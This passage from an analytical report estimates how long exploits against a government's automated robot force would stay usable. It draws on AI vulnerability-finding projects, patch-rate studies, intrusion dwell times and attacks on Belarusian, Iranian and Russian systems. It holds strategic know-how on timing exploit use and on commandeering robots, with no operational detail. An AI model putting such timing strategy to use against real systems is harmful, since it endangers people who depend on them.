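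VulnCheck uses a lower figure of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that this figure covers only flaws the ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The larger number is the better guide to how many exploits have stopped working. Neither includes flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have fixed in their own products, so there is little public evidence of how fast a company with paid programmers can work through a backlog of reported flaws. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of its analysis.

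Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. The outside firms must reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report, and they have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had time to report. To speed things up, Anthropic began sending unreviewed findings to some maintainers who asked for them, and those maintainers then had to check the findings themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and worked through 34. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were real but minor.

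AI can also write patches, but it isn't yet a dependable way to clear the backlog of flaws awaiting repair. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password company 1Password, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases are a severe test, and newer models may do better. But a patch that changes an armed robot's behaviour could be as dangerous as the flaw itself.

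A long queue of flaws waiting to be patched can help an adversary, since an exploit may keep working for months after a defender finds the flaw. But more people know about the flaw by then, and any of them might leak it.

### Whether flaws run out

Security researchers argued long before AI about whether finding flaws makes software safer. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that it did. Attackers learn about a flaw when its patch is published, and they can then attack everyone who has not installed the patch. This harm is worth accepting if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, or if removing it leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. Rescorla thought independent rediscovery was probably rare, and he found no clear sign in public records that the supply of flaws was shrinking.

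Ozment and Schechter replied with their study of OpenBSD, in which people reported flaws in the original code less and less often. This is evidence that the supply of flaws was running out, though over years. OpenBSD's programmers also care unusually about security, so the supply might last longer in an ordinary product, whose programmers keep adding new mistakes.

AI weakens Rescorla's argument about rediscovery. If many people run similar models on the same code, an attacker would probably have found the flaw soon, so the defender gains by finding it first. It is less clear whether AI also exhausts the supply of flaws. Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew from 26,153 to 37,966 between early September and early November, with no sign of slowing. However, Anthropic was also searching more programs with better models, and people had not reviewed most of the new findings. The curl results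 suggest that the supply can run low. People have searched curl's code for decades, and when Stenberg checked five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed in May, only one minor flaw remained.

Duplicate reports can help estimate how many flaws are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Similarly, if two searchers each find 100 flaws in a program and 20 are the same, the program has roughly 100 × 100 ÷ 20, or 500, that such searchers could find. If 80 are the same, it has about 125. But this method assumes that the two searches are independent. Two groups that use the same model will find many of the same flaws even if thousands of others remain. The duplicates that Linux developers see could therefore mean that flaws are running out, or only that everyone is using similar tools.

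### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can remove a whole class of flaws from a piece of software at once. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must or must not do, then proves mathematically that it complies, and a computer checks every step. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

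The libraries already had automated tests that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, explains that the team automatically turned these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the program in each test could not fail with a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the ordinary tests had missed.

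This changes the depletion dispute because a proof establishes that the property it covers holds, while a search that finds nothing leaves open whether flaws remain. If the mistake in the example robot's message routine was a memory error, a proof of this kind for that routine would have exposed it before the robot left the factory. An adversary with a better model would gain nothing by searching the routine for memory errors again.

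However, a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. For example, a proof that the Vision 60 robot dog's control interface never makes a memory error would not have made up for its missing login. A government would also need to specify who may give orders, when a robot must refuse them and how it recovers from a lost connection. The robots' chips, radios and trained models might still contain flaws that no proof about the program covers.

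### A government that scans its own code

A government could use the same tools on its robots' software. It would have some advantages over Glasswing, because it could give a model the source code, the design documents and a few robots for testing, and order its own programmers to fix whatever the model found. Owners of closed software already use such tools on their own code. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes an AI system at Microsoft that found 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking code, including four critical ones that let an attacker run programs remotely.

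An adversary who captures a robot gets only the compiled program, a long list of machine instructions that people find much harder to read than source code. AI reduces this disadvantage. Claude's proofs were about compiled code, so a strong model can evidently reason about it in detail. An adversary who steals the source code avoids this disadvantage and can search the copy again whenever a better model appears. If the government leaves its code unchanged for five years, a copy stolen in the first year is still accurate in the fifth, when the models are far stronger.

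The quality of each side's models matters too. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the company that made it can't notice or block a search for flaws. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, describes a joint British and American government test in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. But a researcher had already used Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities.

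The lag gives a government with access to the best models a head start. If it scans its code on the day a new model comes out, it has roughly half a year to repair what the model finds before an opposition group with open-weight models can run an equally good search. That is ample time to fix one urgent flaw, but may not be enough for thousands, since each needs review, a patch and a test on real machines. The government has no head start against a major power with leading models of its own, and it may be behind if it can't get the best models or refuses to show its secret code to a foreign AI company.

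Regular scanning would probably split flaws into two groups with very different lifetimes. If a government scans every month and needs three months to install a repair, an exploit for a flaw that the scan can detect lasts four months at most. An exploit for a flaw that the scan misses might last for years, as in RAND's data, so an average across both groups would be misleading. A sensible adversary would search with a different model from the government's, or have its best people search the parts of the software that models handle badly. A different model might not help much if it misses the same flaws.

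For common parts such as the Linux kernel, the earlier guess of one to two years now looks too long. A few months seems more likely if the government installs every patch promptly, although this estimate rests mostly on testimony from the people who maintain and sell exploits for such software. The worst case is purpose-built code that nobody scans. A flaw there may still stay usable for RAND's 6.9 years or longer, and adversaries with AI can find more of them.

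### States that keep flaws secret

A government with an automated force might also collect flaws in other people's software for its own spying and attacks. American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep such a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI will find so many vulnerabilities that this process must change. Daniel knows the process well, having coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House under President Obama.

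The evidence on rediscovery supports the case for change. Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when an agency can expect to be the only one that knows about it for years. If rival states search the same software with similar models, they are more likely to have already found a flaw that the agency is leaving open in its own country. A committee that weighs flaws one at a time would struggle if AI found thousands. An agency could disclose more of them, since replacements are easy to find, but it might be tempted to hoard more because each one expires sooner.

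*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between the offensive and defensive uses of flaws. An automated force would worsen that tension for its owner, because its robots would probably share an operating system, radios or chips with the foreign systems its spies want to enter. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects widespread vulnerabilities to drive incidents again, as in 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm crippled internet activity worldwide. A government that keeps a Linux flaw secret for its spies also leaves it in every robot that runs Linux. It could quietly patch only its own robots, but an adversary who captured one robot before the patch and another after it could compare their software and find the flaw.

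## Detection and recovery after a flaw is first used

An adversary who has kept an exploit secret for years may lose it by using it once. How quickly that happens depends mostly on what the exploit does. If a foreign intelligence service uses a flaw to watch through a robot army's cameras, the robots keep working as usual, and their owner may notice nothing for months. If the service makes the robots halt or disobey, everyone near them sees it at once.

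### Quiet and visible use

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) distinguishes between an exploit's persistence and its stealth. Persistence, *P*, is the probability that the exploit will still work next year if its holder doesn't use it now. Stealth, *S*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does. RAND's estimate of 6.9 years for the mean lifetime of an exploit implies a persistence of about 0.87. An exploit used for spying might have a stealth almost as high, while one that halts every robot in the country has a stealth close to zero.

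Axelrod and Iliev use these probabilities to work out when to attack. Their model assumes that the holder knows how much is at stake this year but not in any later year. The holder sets a threshold and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance of that in a given year, *G* the average gain from an attack, and *w* the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The exploit's value *V* is then

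*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*, which gives *V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and *w* is 0.9. If the exploit halts the robots and has RAND's persistence, the holder does best to wait for a year when the stakes are 16 or 32. If the mean lifetime is six months, the holder does best to attack in any year when the stakes are at least 2. A spying exploit whose stealth equals its persistence is worth using every year. A government that shortens the life of exploits by scanning its code may face visible attacks over smaller matters, because its enemies have less reason to wait. In practice, an adversary can only guess at an exploit's stealth and persistence.

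Some attackers exploit a flaw in secret and reveal themselves later. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who had begun exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. In late September they emailed executives at the affected companies to say they had stolen the companies' data. An intruder in a robot army's command network could likewise spend weeks learning how the network works before halting anything.

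An attack can also do physical damage without being noticed. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet went undetected for 17 months while it damaged Iranian centrifuges and kept the control panel from showing their changed speed. An exploit that made police robots overlook a few chosen people might be just as hard to notice.

### How long quiet attacks go unnoticed

The best-known measurement, *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), is now dated. It used records from the antivirus company Symantec, where Bilge and Dumitras worked. The records listed the program files that 11 million computers had downloaded, including files that nobody yet knew were malicious. Once a vulnerability had become public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could look up when those files first appeared.

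"Before We Knew It" (2012) identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months and a mean of 312 days. These durations are lower bounds, since the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew about, many because the malicious file changed from one copy to the next.

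The 312 days measure how long attackers could use a flaw against anyone before it became public. A particular victim might have suffered for only the last week of that time. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which probably helped to keep those flaws secret. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it, so even a very widespread attack can go unnoticed if the machines keep working.

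For individual victims, the usual measure is dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside a network before being detected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

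The overall median is a poor guide for a security force because it includes many intrusions by criminals who reveal themselves to demand quick payment. The most likely intruders in a robot army's network are intelligence services, so 122 days is a better starting estimate. Even that may be too low, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually found.

Kutscher reports much longer dwell times, of nearly 400 days, for BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that spies installed on network equipment. Such devices have little storage and can't run the usual security software. Many organisations also delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder they can no longer tell how it got in. A patrol robot with a small onboard computer could have the same weaknesses, although a government could reduce them by storing the robots' logs centrally for years.

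Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, and in the rest they learned of it from someone else. A secretive government might get fewer warnings from outsiders, because few of them could see its network and some of those might prefer to stay silent.

In Google's yearly count of zero-days, Charrier and colleagues found 90 unknown flaws that attackers were caught using in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count includes only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed, and the total is unknown. Fourteen of the 90 were in edge devices, such as routers, and Google thinks the true number is higher because those devices are hard to monitor. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups, which suggests that an adversary without skilled developers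 can buy what it needs.

### From the first alarm to a tested fix

When robots halt in the street, their owner knows at once that something is wrong, whereas noticing is the slowest part of dealing with a quiet attack. Finding the cause can still take a while. On 18 December 2023 a failure disrupted about 70% of Iran's fuel stations, and the oil minister blamed a "software problem", according to IranWire. A group called Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility the same day. Anyone can claim credit for a breakdown, though, and Dawn (2023) reported that Iran's civil defence agency, which handles cybersecurity, was still considering all possible causes.

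Public statements may also hide what officials know. When the Russian airline Aeroflot lost its computer systems in July 2025, the company and the transport ministry cited an "IT failure" while prosecutors were already investigating a suspected cyberattack (The Moscow Times, *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO's Flight History After Cyberattack*, 2025).

Owners often have to contain an attack before they understand it, because waiting gives the attacker time to do more damage. Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia's flagship airline* (2025), which summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet The Bell, reports that intruders at Aeroflot had started a process meant to wipe about 10,000 workstations. The airline first cut its offices' outside communications and then began switching off the power to entire floors.

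The next job is to find out how the attackers got in and what they left behind. Aeroflot had backups, but it was often unclear which were free of malicious software. The owner of a robot army could have the same problem with the master copy of its software. If an intruder might have altered that copy, reinstalling it could give the intruder access to every robot again. The owner would need a copy from before the intrusion. After a 400-day intrusion, that copy would lack more than a year of patches.

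An owner in a hurry could restart the machines without finding the flaw, but the adversary might then halt them again. Aeroflot's experience shows the danger of an incomplete repair. Investigators had removed the hackers from the network of Bakka Soft, one of its contractors, in January 2025, but the company added no further protection and the hackers were back in May.

How long it takes to write a fix depends on the flaw. Older research that Bilge and Dumitras cite found that a patch was ready on the day of disclosure for 43% of the vulnerabilities that software makers eventually patched, and that Microsoft and Apple each left some flaws unpatched for more than 180 days. A government whose robots had stopped would work far faster than that. But it would be starting during the attack, while software makers often learn of a flaw privately and can start on the patch before the flaw is disclosed.

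Skipping tests on a patch is risky even in an emergency. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study suggesting that more than 10% of security patches contain bugs of their own. A careful owner would try the patch on a small group of robots first, leaving the rest idle or exposed in the meantime. Nobody has published figures for how long such a test would take.

### Four attacks on authoritarian states

Hackers have disabled several civilian systems that authoritarian governments rely on, and four of these attacks have dates that allow a rough comparison.

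| Attack | Access began | What failed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian railway, 24 January 2022 | December 2021 (attackers' claim) | Online ticket sales; some freight traffic (attackers' claim) | Tickets for numbered seats back online after two days, others still unavailable |
| Belarusian railway, 27 February 2022 | Unknown | Automated traffic control (attackers' claim) | Traffic control apparently back by 28 February |
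| Iranian fuel stations, 18 December 2023 | Unknown | About 70% of stations | Almost all stations working the next day, but only 40% taking subsidised-fuel cards (official account) |
| Aeroflot, 28 July 2025 | May 2025, after an earlier intrusion found in January | Company-wide computer systems; 108 flights cancelled | Flight schedule restored the next day (company's account); some tasks still manual months later |

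The Cyber Partisans, an anonymous group that opposes the Belarusian ruler Alexander Lukashenko, claimed both railway attacks. According to SecurityWeek, a spokeswoman said the group had first broken in during December and had reached the signalling system, but left it alone for safety reasons. RFE/RL reported that the state railway called the January intrusion minor and said it had only slowed electronic ticket sales. The two-day recovery time comes from Charter97, an opposition news site.

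The second railway attack came as Russian troops were invading Ukraine from Belarus. The group said it had forced the trains into manual control to slow those troops, but Bloomberg could not verify the claim (Fortune, 2022). The traffic control system seemed to be working again by the next day, according to *Belarusian Railways allegedly hacked to slow troop transport* (2022).

Accounts of Iran's recovery differ. The figures in the table come from the head of the state fuel distributor, quoted by IranWire. Iran International's *Sixty Percent Of Iran's Gas Stations Down After Cyber Attack* (2023) reported that only 40% of stations were operating the next morning, and that those took only cash. According to The Record, Predatory Sparrow claimed to have breached the stations' central servers, and the Iranian authorities did not comment. If true, this would explain how a single attack reached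 thousands of stations.

Aeroflot is the best-documented case. The Cyber Partisans and a second group, Silent Crow, said they had been inside its networks for about a year and had destroyed 7,000 servers. The Record reports that The Bell's sources described a shorter stay, with the hackers re-entering in May and gaining lasting access by midsummer. Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025) quotes an unnamed company source who said internal systems were back within 24 hours, and an outside analyst who thought full recovery could take up to six months. The analyst seems to have been closer, since employees had to assign pilots to flights by hand for months afterwards.

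In all four cases, part of the main service returned within about two days, even where the computers behind it took far longer to repair. This was partly because people filled in for the machines. Fuel stations accepted cash, and Aeroflot's staff planned flights manually. An automated force with few human enforcers would have hardly anyone to fill in for it, so it could take longer to resume work than these cases suggest.

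A robot force could recover faster than Aeroflot did, for two reasons. A ruler whose survival depended on the robots would assign every available engineer to fixing them, which an airline can't expect. Aeroflot also had to rebuild many different systems, while a single fix might work for every robot of the same model.

We can learn little about zero-days from the attacks, because none of the reports attributes an attack to one. The Cyber Partisans claimed that they got into Aeroflot with a director's password, unchanged since 2022, and that the airline still ran Windows XP. In a technical report, Aeroflot's contractors blamed missing two-factor authentication and Bakka Soft's remote access. Changing passwords and closing a contractor's connection take much less time than finding an unknown flaw in a robot's software.

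The attackers may also have held back. The Cyber Partisans' statement about the railway signals suggests this, and Predatory Sparrow said it had limited the fuel attack to spare the emergency services. A hostile army would have less reason to hold back.

### What a short outage is worth

Iran's government survived a day of disrupted fuel stations without much trouble because nobody was trying to overthrow it during the disruption. A brief outage is far more dangerous when an adversary has forces ready to act during it.

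On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan ruler Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. President Trump said the city's lights had mostly gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". Former officials and security experts saw several signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) is more cautious. At least three electrical substations had physical damage, and experts who examined the images thought the damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said power came back within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also stresses that the cyber operations' contribution remains unclear.

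The raid did not need long outages, whatever caused them. Mark Montgomery, a retired American rear admiral, told CyberScoop that the campaign had probably taken months to prepare and a single night to carry out. He described cyberattacks as reversible and therefore temporary, and suggested that one might have come first to let more missiles through. The missiles could then have done damage that engineers couldn't quickly repair.

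A well-timed cyberattack does not guarantee military success. The suspected Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat in 2022 came at 6 a.m. Kyiv time, exactly when the invasion of Ukraine began, according to O'Reilly's *D-Day in Kyiv*. Ukraine lost satellite connections, but Russia failed to take Kyiv.

Short delays can also help a defender. Emily Ferris of RUSI said that sabotage of the Belarusian railways, some of it by railway workers, had probably added to Russia's problems in northern Ukraine. Without automated signals, trains had to run very slowly. But Ferris found it hard to separate the effect of the sabotage from that of poor Russian planning.

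Protesters would find a short outage harder to use than an army would. Soldiers can wait near the border until a set time, but a crowd has to know when to come out. If a foreign intelligence service tells thousands of people in advance that the robots will stop at noon on Friday, the government will probably find out too. If it tells nobody, the robots may be working again before enough people have gathered. An opposition would do better with an exploit it could use during a protest already under way.

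### When the owner switches the machines off

An owner who shuts down machines to contain an attack may give the adversary what it wanted. This happened on a small scale in July 2025 to Russian volunteers who distribute "1001", altered software that makes Chinese DJI drones more useful in war. They supply it through special laptops, called terminals, at hundreds of service centres.

Intruders got into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then turned the servers off. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the developers thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had tampered with the drone software. They still told the service centres to stop using the terminals. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, Shakirov estimates from the group's own totals that the pause delayed 500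 to 560 drone conversions a day, although there were other ways to convert drones.

The developers later checked the software from the week before the attack and found no changes. Shakirov gives no date for the return to normal, though The Record later called the disruption brief. As far as anyone knows, the intruders did not take control of any drones. Some of the delay came from the owners' caution, which was sensible because tampered software could have spread to every drone the centres handled.

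A government with an automated force would face a harsher version of this choice. Suppose an adversary takes over 30 police robots in one city and marches them towards the governor's office. The government can either leave its other robots running and risk the adversary taking them over too, or switch them off and have no police.

An adversary who only wants to stop the force might therefore need much less than full control of it. A convincing demonstration on a few machines could be enough, and so might a bluff by someone whose exploit no longer works. A government that had already shut down its robots over a false alarm might hesitate the next time, which would give more time to an adversary who really could commandeer them.

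## How fast a fix reaches every machine

Once engineers have a patch for the flaw that stopped a robot army, they still have to install it on the robots. Nobody has timed this for an automated force, but more than twenty years of measurements on ordinary computers consistently show that most machines get a fix fairly soon, while some go without one for months or years.

### The shape of the curve

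Researchers usually plot the share of machines still vulnerable against days since the patch came out. The simplest curve has a constant half-life *h*, meaning that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the fix every *h* days. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is then 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues recount in *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) that server owners patched a 2002 OpenSSL flaw in two waves, first when the flaw became public and again when a worm began to exploit it. Most of the patching in each wave took place within two weeks, and there was almost none after a month. This pattern differs from the exponential decay curve that Eric Rescorla fitted to the same flaw. His curve had a half-life of 6.3 days, which would have left fewer than 4% of the servers vulnerable after a month.

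A later study, based on 30 million scans by the security company Qualys, found half-lives of 20 to 30 days, but for some flaws the number of vulnerable machines did not fall at all. Six months after the announcement that a faulty version of Linux had created weak encryption keys, 30% of the affected servers were still vulnerable. A half-life therefore describes the first few weeks fairly well but is a poor guide to when the last machines will be fixed. Many of those machines probably belong to people who have forgotten about them or decided to leave them alone, so more time does little to get them fixed.

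### Ten programs on Windows computers

Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities that became public between 2008 and 2012 in ten popular Windows programs. They used Symantec records from 8.4 million computers, the same kind of records that "Before We Knew It" used. The table gives the results for six of the programs.

| Program | Days to patch half of computers | Days to patch 90% | Share of updates that reached 90% |
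|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Safari | 123 | 651 | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

Each number of days is a median that covers only the updates that reached the given share of vulnerable computers. Most Firefox updates never reached 90% during the study, so Firefox's median at 90%, which is lower than Chrome's, covers only a minority of its updates. Users of Wireshark, a network analysis tool, had to install every update by hand, and none of its updates reached even half of the vulnerable computers.

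Nappa and colleagues could also date exploits for 54 of the flaws. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch when the exploit appeared. The true share was probably lower, because some attackers must have had an exploit before anyone recorded it. An attacker in those years could therefore do nearly as well with a published flaw as with a zero-day.

Patching speed depended heavily on who ran the computers. Across the ten programs, security analysts' computers took a median of 18 days to reach the halfway point, compared with 45 for all users. Automatic updating helped less than one might expect. Versions that updated themselves silently took 27 days, and those that users updated by hand took 41.

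Some computers stayed vulnerable for a long time partly because a computer could hold several copies of the same flawed code. Half of the computers had Flash both in the browser and inside another Adobe product, so a user could patch one copy and believe the problem was solved. A patched computer could also become vulnerable again when somebody installed an old version. A police force would reintroduce a flaw in the same way if it took a robot out of a warehouse after a year and sent it on patrol with its old software.

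### Patching in 2025 and 2026

Newer figures show little sign that organisations have got faster. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations in the study took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, to tell organisations what to fix first. The organisations in the study had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on that list, down from 38%.

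Verizon's patching curve uses Qualys records that count instances, each being one flaw on one machine. According to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% stayed open with no prospect of a fix. A constant half-life that left 35% open after 28 days would be about 18 days, and would leave only 0.1% open after six months. The real curve falls faster than this at the start and much more slowly at the end. Even so, Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* reports that the best-run organisations still had 60–70% of instances open after seven days.

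Organisations close 65% of instances within 28 days but need 43 days to patch the typical flaw, probably because a flaw counts as "fully patched" only once every machine is patched. If an organisation patches 99 servers in a week and the last one after two months, it closes nearly all of its instances quickly, but the flaw isn't fully patched for two months. The speed of closing instances matters more to the owner of a robot force who wants to get most of the robots working again, but if any vulnerable robot could be turned on a crowd, the time taken to patch the last one is more important.

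Abbasi says the slowdown came from a heavier load, since organisations fixed more instances than in any earlier year but the total grew by 78%. Qualys has a commercial interest in the conclusion that only automated patching can keep up. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a government whose AI tools find thousands of flaws in its robots. Engineers would put a flaw that had just halted the army at the front of the queue. A flaw that nobody had used yet might wait behind hundreds of others, even if an adversary was saving it for later.

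In October 2026, the credit-rating agency Moody's published figures showing slower patching. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for the rest, a difference of only 20 days.

Moody's figure of 87 days is probably longer than Verizon's 43 partly because the two counts start at different times. Moody's counts from the day a flaw becomes public, while Verizon seems to count from the day an organisation detects it on its own machines, which can be weeks later. The two samples also cover different companies. Moody's data is from February 2026, and its analysts warn that repair times may have changed since.

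### One owner, one fix

These organisations each decide when to patch. A government that owned every robot could send the patch to all of them, and one fix would remove the flaw from every machine for the same reason they all had it, which is that they were alike.

An older study of 300 million Windows Update users, cited by Nappa and colleagues, suggests how fast automatic updates could deliver a fix: 80% of users received a new patch within 24 hours. At a constant rate, that is a half-life of about ten hours for unpatched machines. The study also found that 90% of users had every earlier patch, whereas fewer than 5% had been fully up to date before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default.

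Two studies of Chrome, which updates itself, measured very different update speeds. A study of visits to Google's servers found that 97% of active copies had a new version within 21 days, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome patches took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable computers and 447 days to reach 95%. The first study covered only browsers in use, while the second included copies that sat unopened for months. A similar gap could arise between robots on patrol and robots in storage. However, a government should have a record of where each robot is, which Google does not have for copies of Chrome.

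A uniform force also needs only one patch and one set of tests. If a government bought robots from two makers, each would have to issue its own fix, even for a flaw in code that both used. The vulnerabilities that Nappa and colleagues studied included 80 in code shared by two programs. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart. During that gap, an attacker could study the first patch to work out how to attack the second program. Variety within one company did less harm, since companies that maintained several versions of a program were not noticeably slower to release patches.

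CISA's current guidance recommends fixing some flaws within three days if attackers are already using them, but completing the patch may take longer. Three days is far shorter than the medians from Verizon and Moody's, although most of the organisations in those samples aren't under CISA's authority. A government with direct control over its machines could come closer to the Windows figure, provided the machines were switched on, reachable, and able to run the new software.

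### Machines that move and fight

An office computer can restart overnight without much harm, but a robot that restarts on patrol is useless until it finishes. A bad patch could also kill someone, so the robot's owner has good reason to test patches for longer than a browser company would.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes delays in patching weapons. Officials from one weapons programme said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months because the system was so complicated. Some weapons in the field had to return to particular sites to be patched. In another programme, testers found that only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment had been fixed. Officials there said they had worked out a solution, but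 the contractor had failed to implement it.

Contracts can also delay a fix. In 2021, GAO found that three of the five weapons programmes whose contracts it reviewed had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements. A government with such a contract may have to negotiate a price for the repair while its robots are still vulnerable. These programmes were dealing with flaws that had not yet stopped anything, so they are a better guide to how long a fix takes before a flaw is exploited than to how long it takes in an emergency. After an attack, a ruler would probably accept only a few days of testing and the risk of a faulty fix.

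Taking robots offline for an update need not delay a fix by much. If an update takes an hour and the government can spare 5% of its robots at a time, it can update the whole force in 20 hours. Robots in combat are harder to spare, and a commander who expects an attack that night may refuse the update, even though the enemy might use the flaw to begin the attack.

Lost contact is a more serious obstacle. A robot may be underground, out of radio range, or in an area where the enemy is jamming signals. The attack itself may also stop a robot from accepting a patch. For example, the hidden software that Makris described for the Unitree robots could block firmware updates. Networks cut off from the internet tend to take even longer to patch, and a flaw in a trained AI model may need retraining instead of a patch.

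Robots that can't take a patch over the network have to wait for a mechanic. In a hypothetical force of 10,000 robots, 9,000 might accept the patch within a day. Mechanics who can repair 50 a day would then need 20 days to patch the other 1,000, so a half-life measured on the first day would underestimate how long the last robots stay vulnerable. The government could shorten the wait by training more mechanics, an option software companies don't have for computers their customers have forgotten.

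The last 1,000 unpatched robots matter more if the adversary can commandeer the machines than if it can only stop them. If it can only stop them, 9,000 working robots would probably be enough to restore control of the streets, and the flaw would stop being useful after a day or so. If it can commandeer them, 1,000 armed robots would remain dangerous for weeks unless somebody could disable them another way.

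Old hardware can make a patch impossible. A robot may last 15 years, while the maker of its radio chip stops supporting it after five. Even when every supplier still supports its parts, a repair has to pass from one supplier to the next. Nappa and colleagues cite a median of 30 to 40 weeks to patch flaws in Android's kernel and device drivers, because each phone manufacturer had to deliver the fix to its own customers. A robot built from bought-in parts would depend on a similar chain of suppliers, and a flaw in common software could be public for months before the robot's maker passed on the repair.

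Suppliers may also refuse to help. A government under sanctions could lose updates from a foreign maker when it most needs them, and the maker's own government could order it to withhold a patch. Engineers can sometimes repair a program without its source code, but they need longer and are more likely to break something. Russian volunteers who altered the software of DJI drones showed that outsiders can modify a foreign machine's software and supply it to thousands of users, but they also created a new central system that intruders could attack.

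The Unitree flaw is the closest case to a slow repair in a real fleet of robots. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, it stopped replying in July, and they made the flaw public in September. Unitree announced only after that that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The robots therefore stayed vulnerable for at least four months after Unitree learned of the flaw. A government that relied on such robots could put more pressure on the company than two researchers could, but only if it knew about the flaw, and the company might not tell it.

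### What a patch gives away

Rescorla warned that attackers learn about a flaw from its patch. They can compare the program before and after the change, see which check the programmers added, and work out what the old version would have let through. Nappa and colleagues note that researchers had automated part of this work before 2015. In a summary of its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) therefore treats every patch as a disclosure. It argues that as AI speeds up this analysis, how quickly owners install patches matters more than whether a patch exists.

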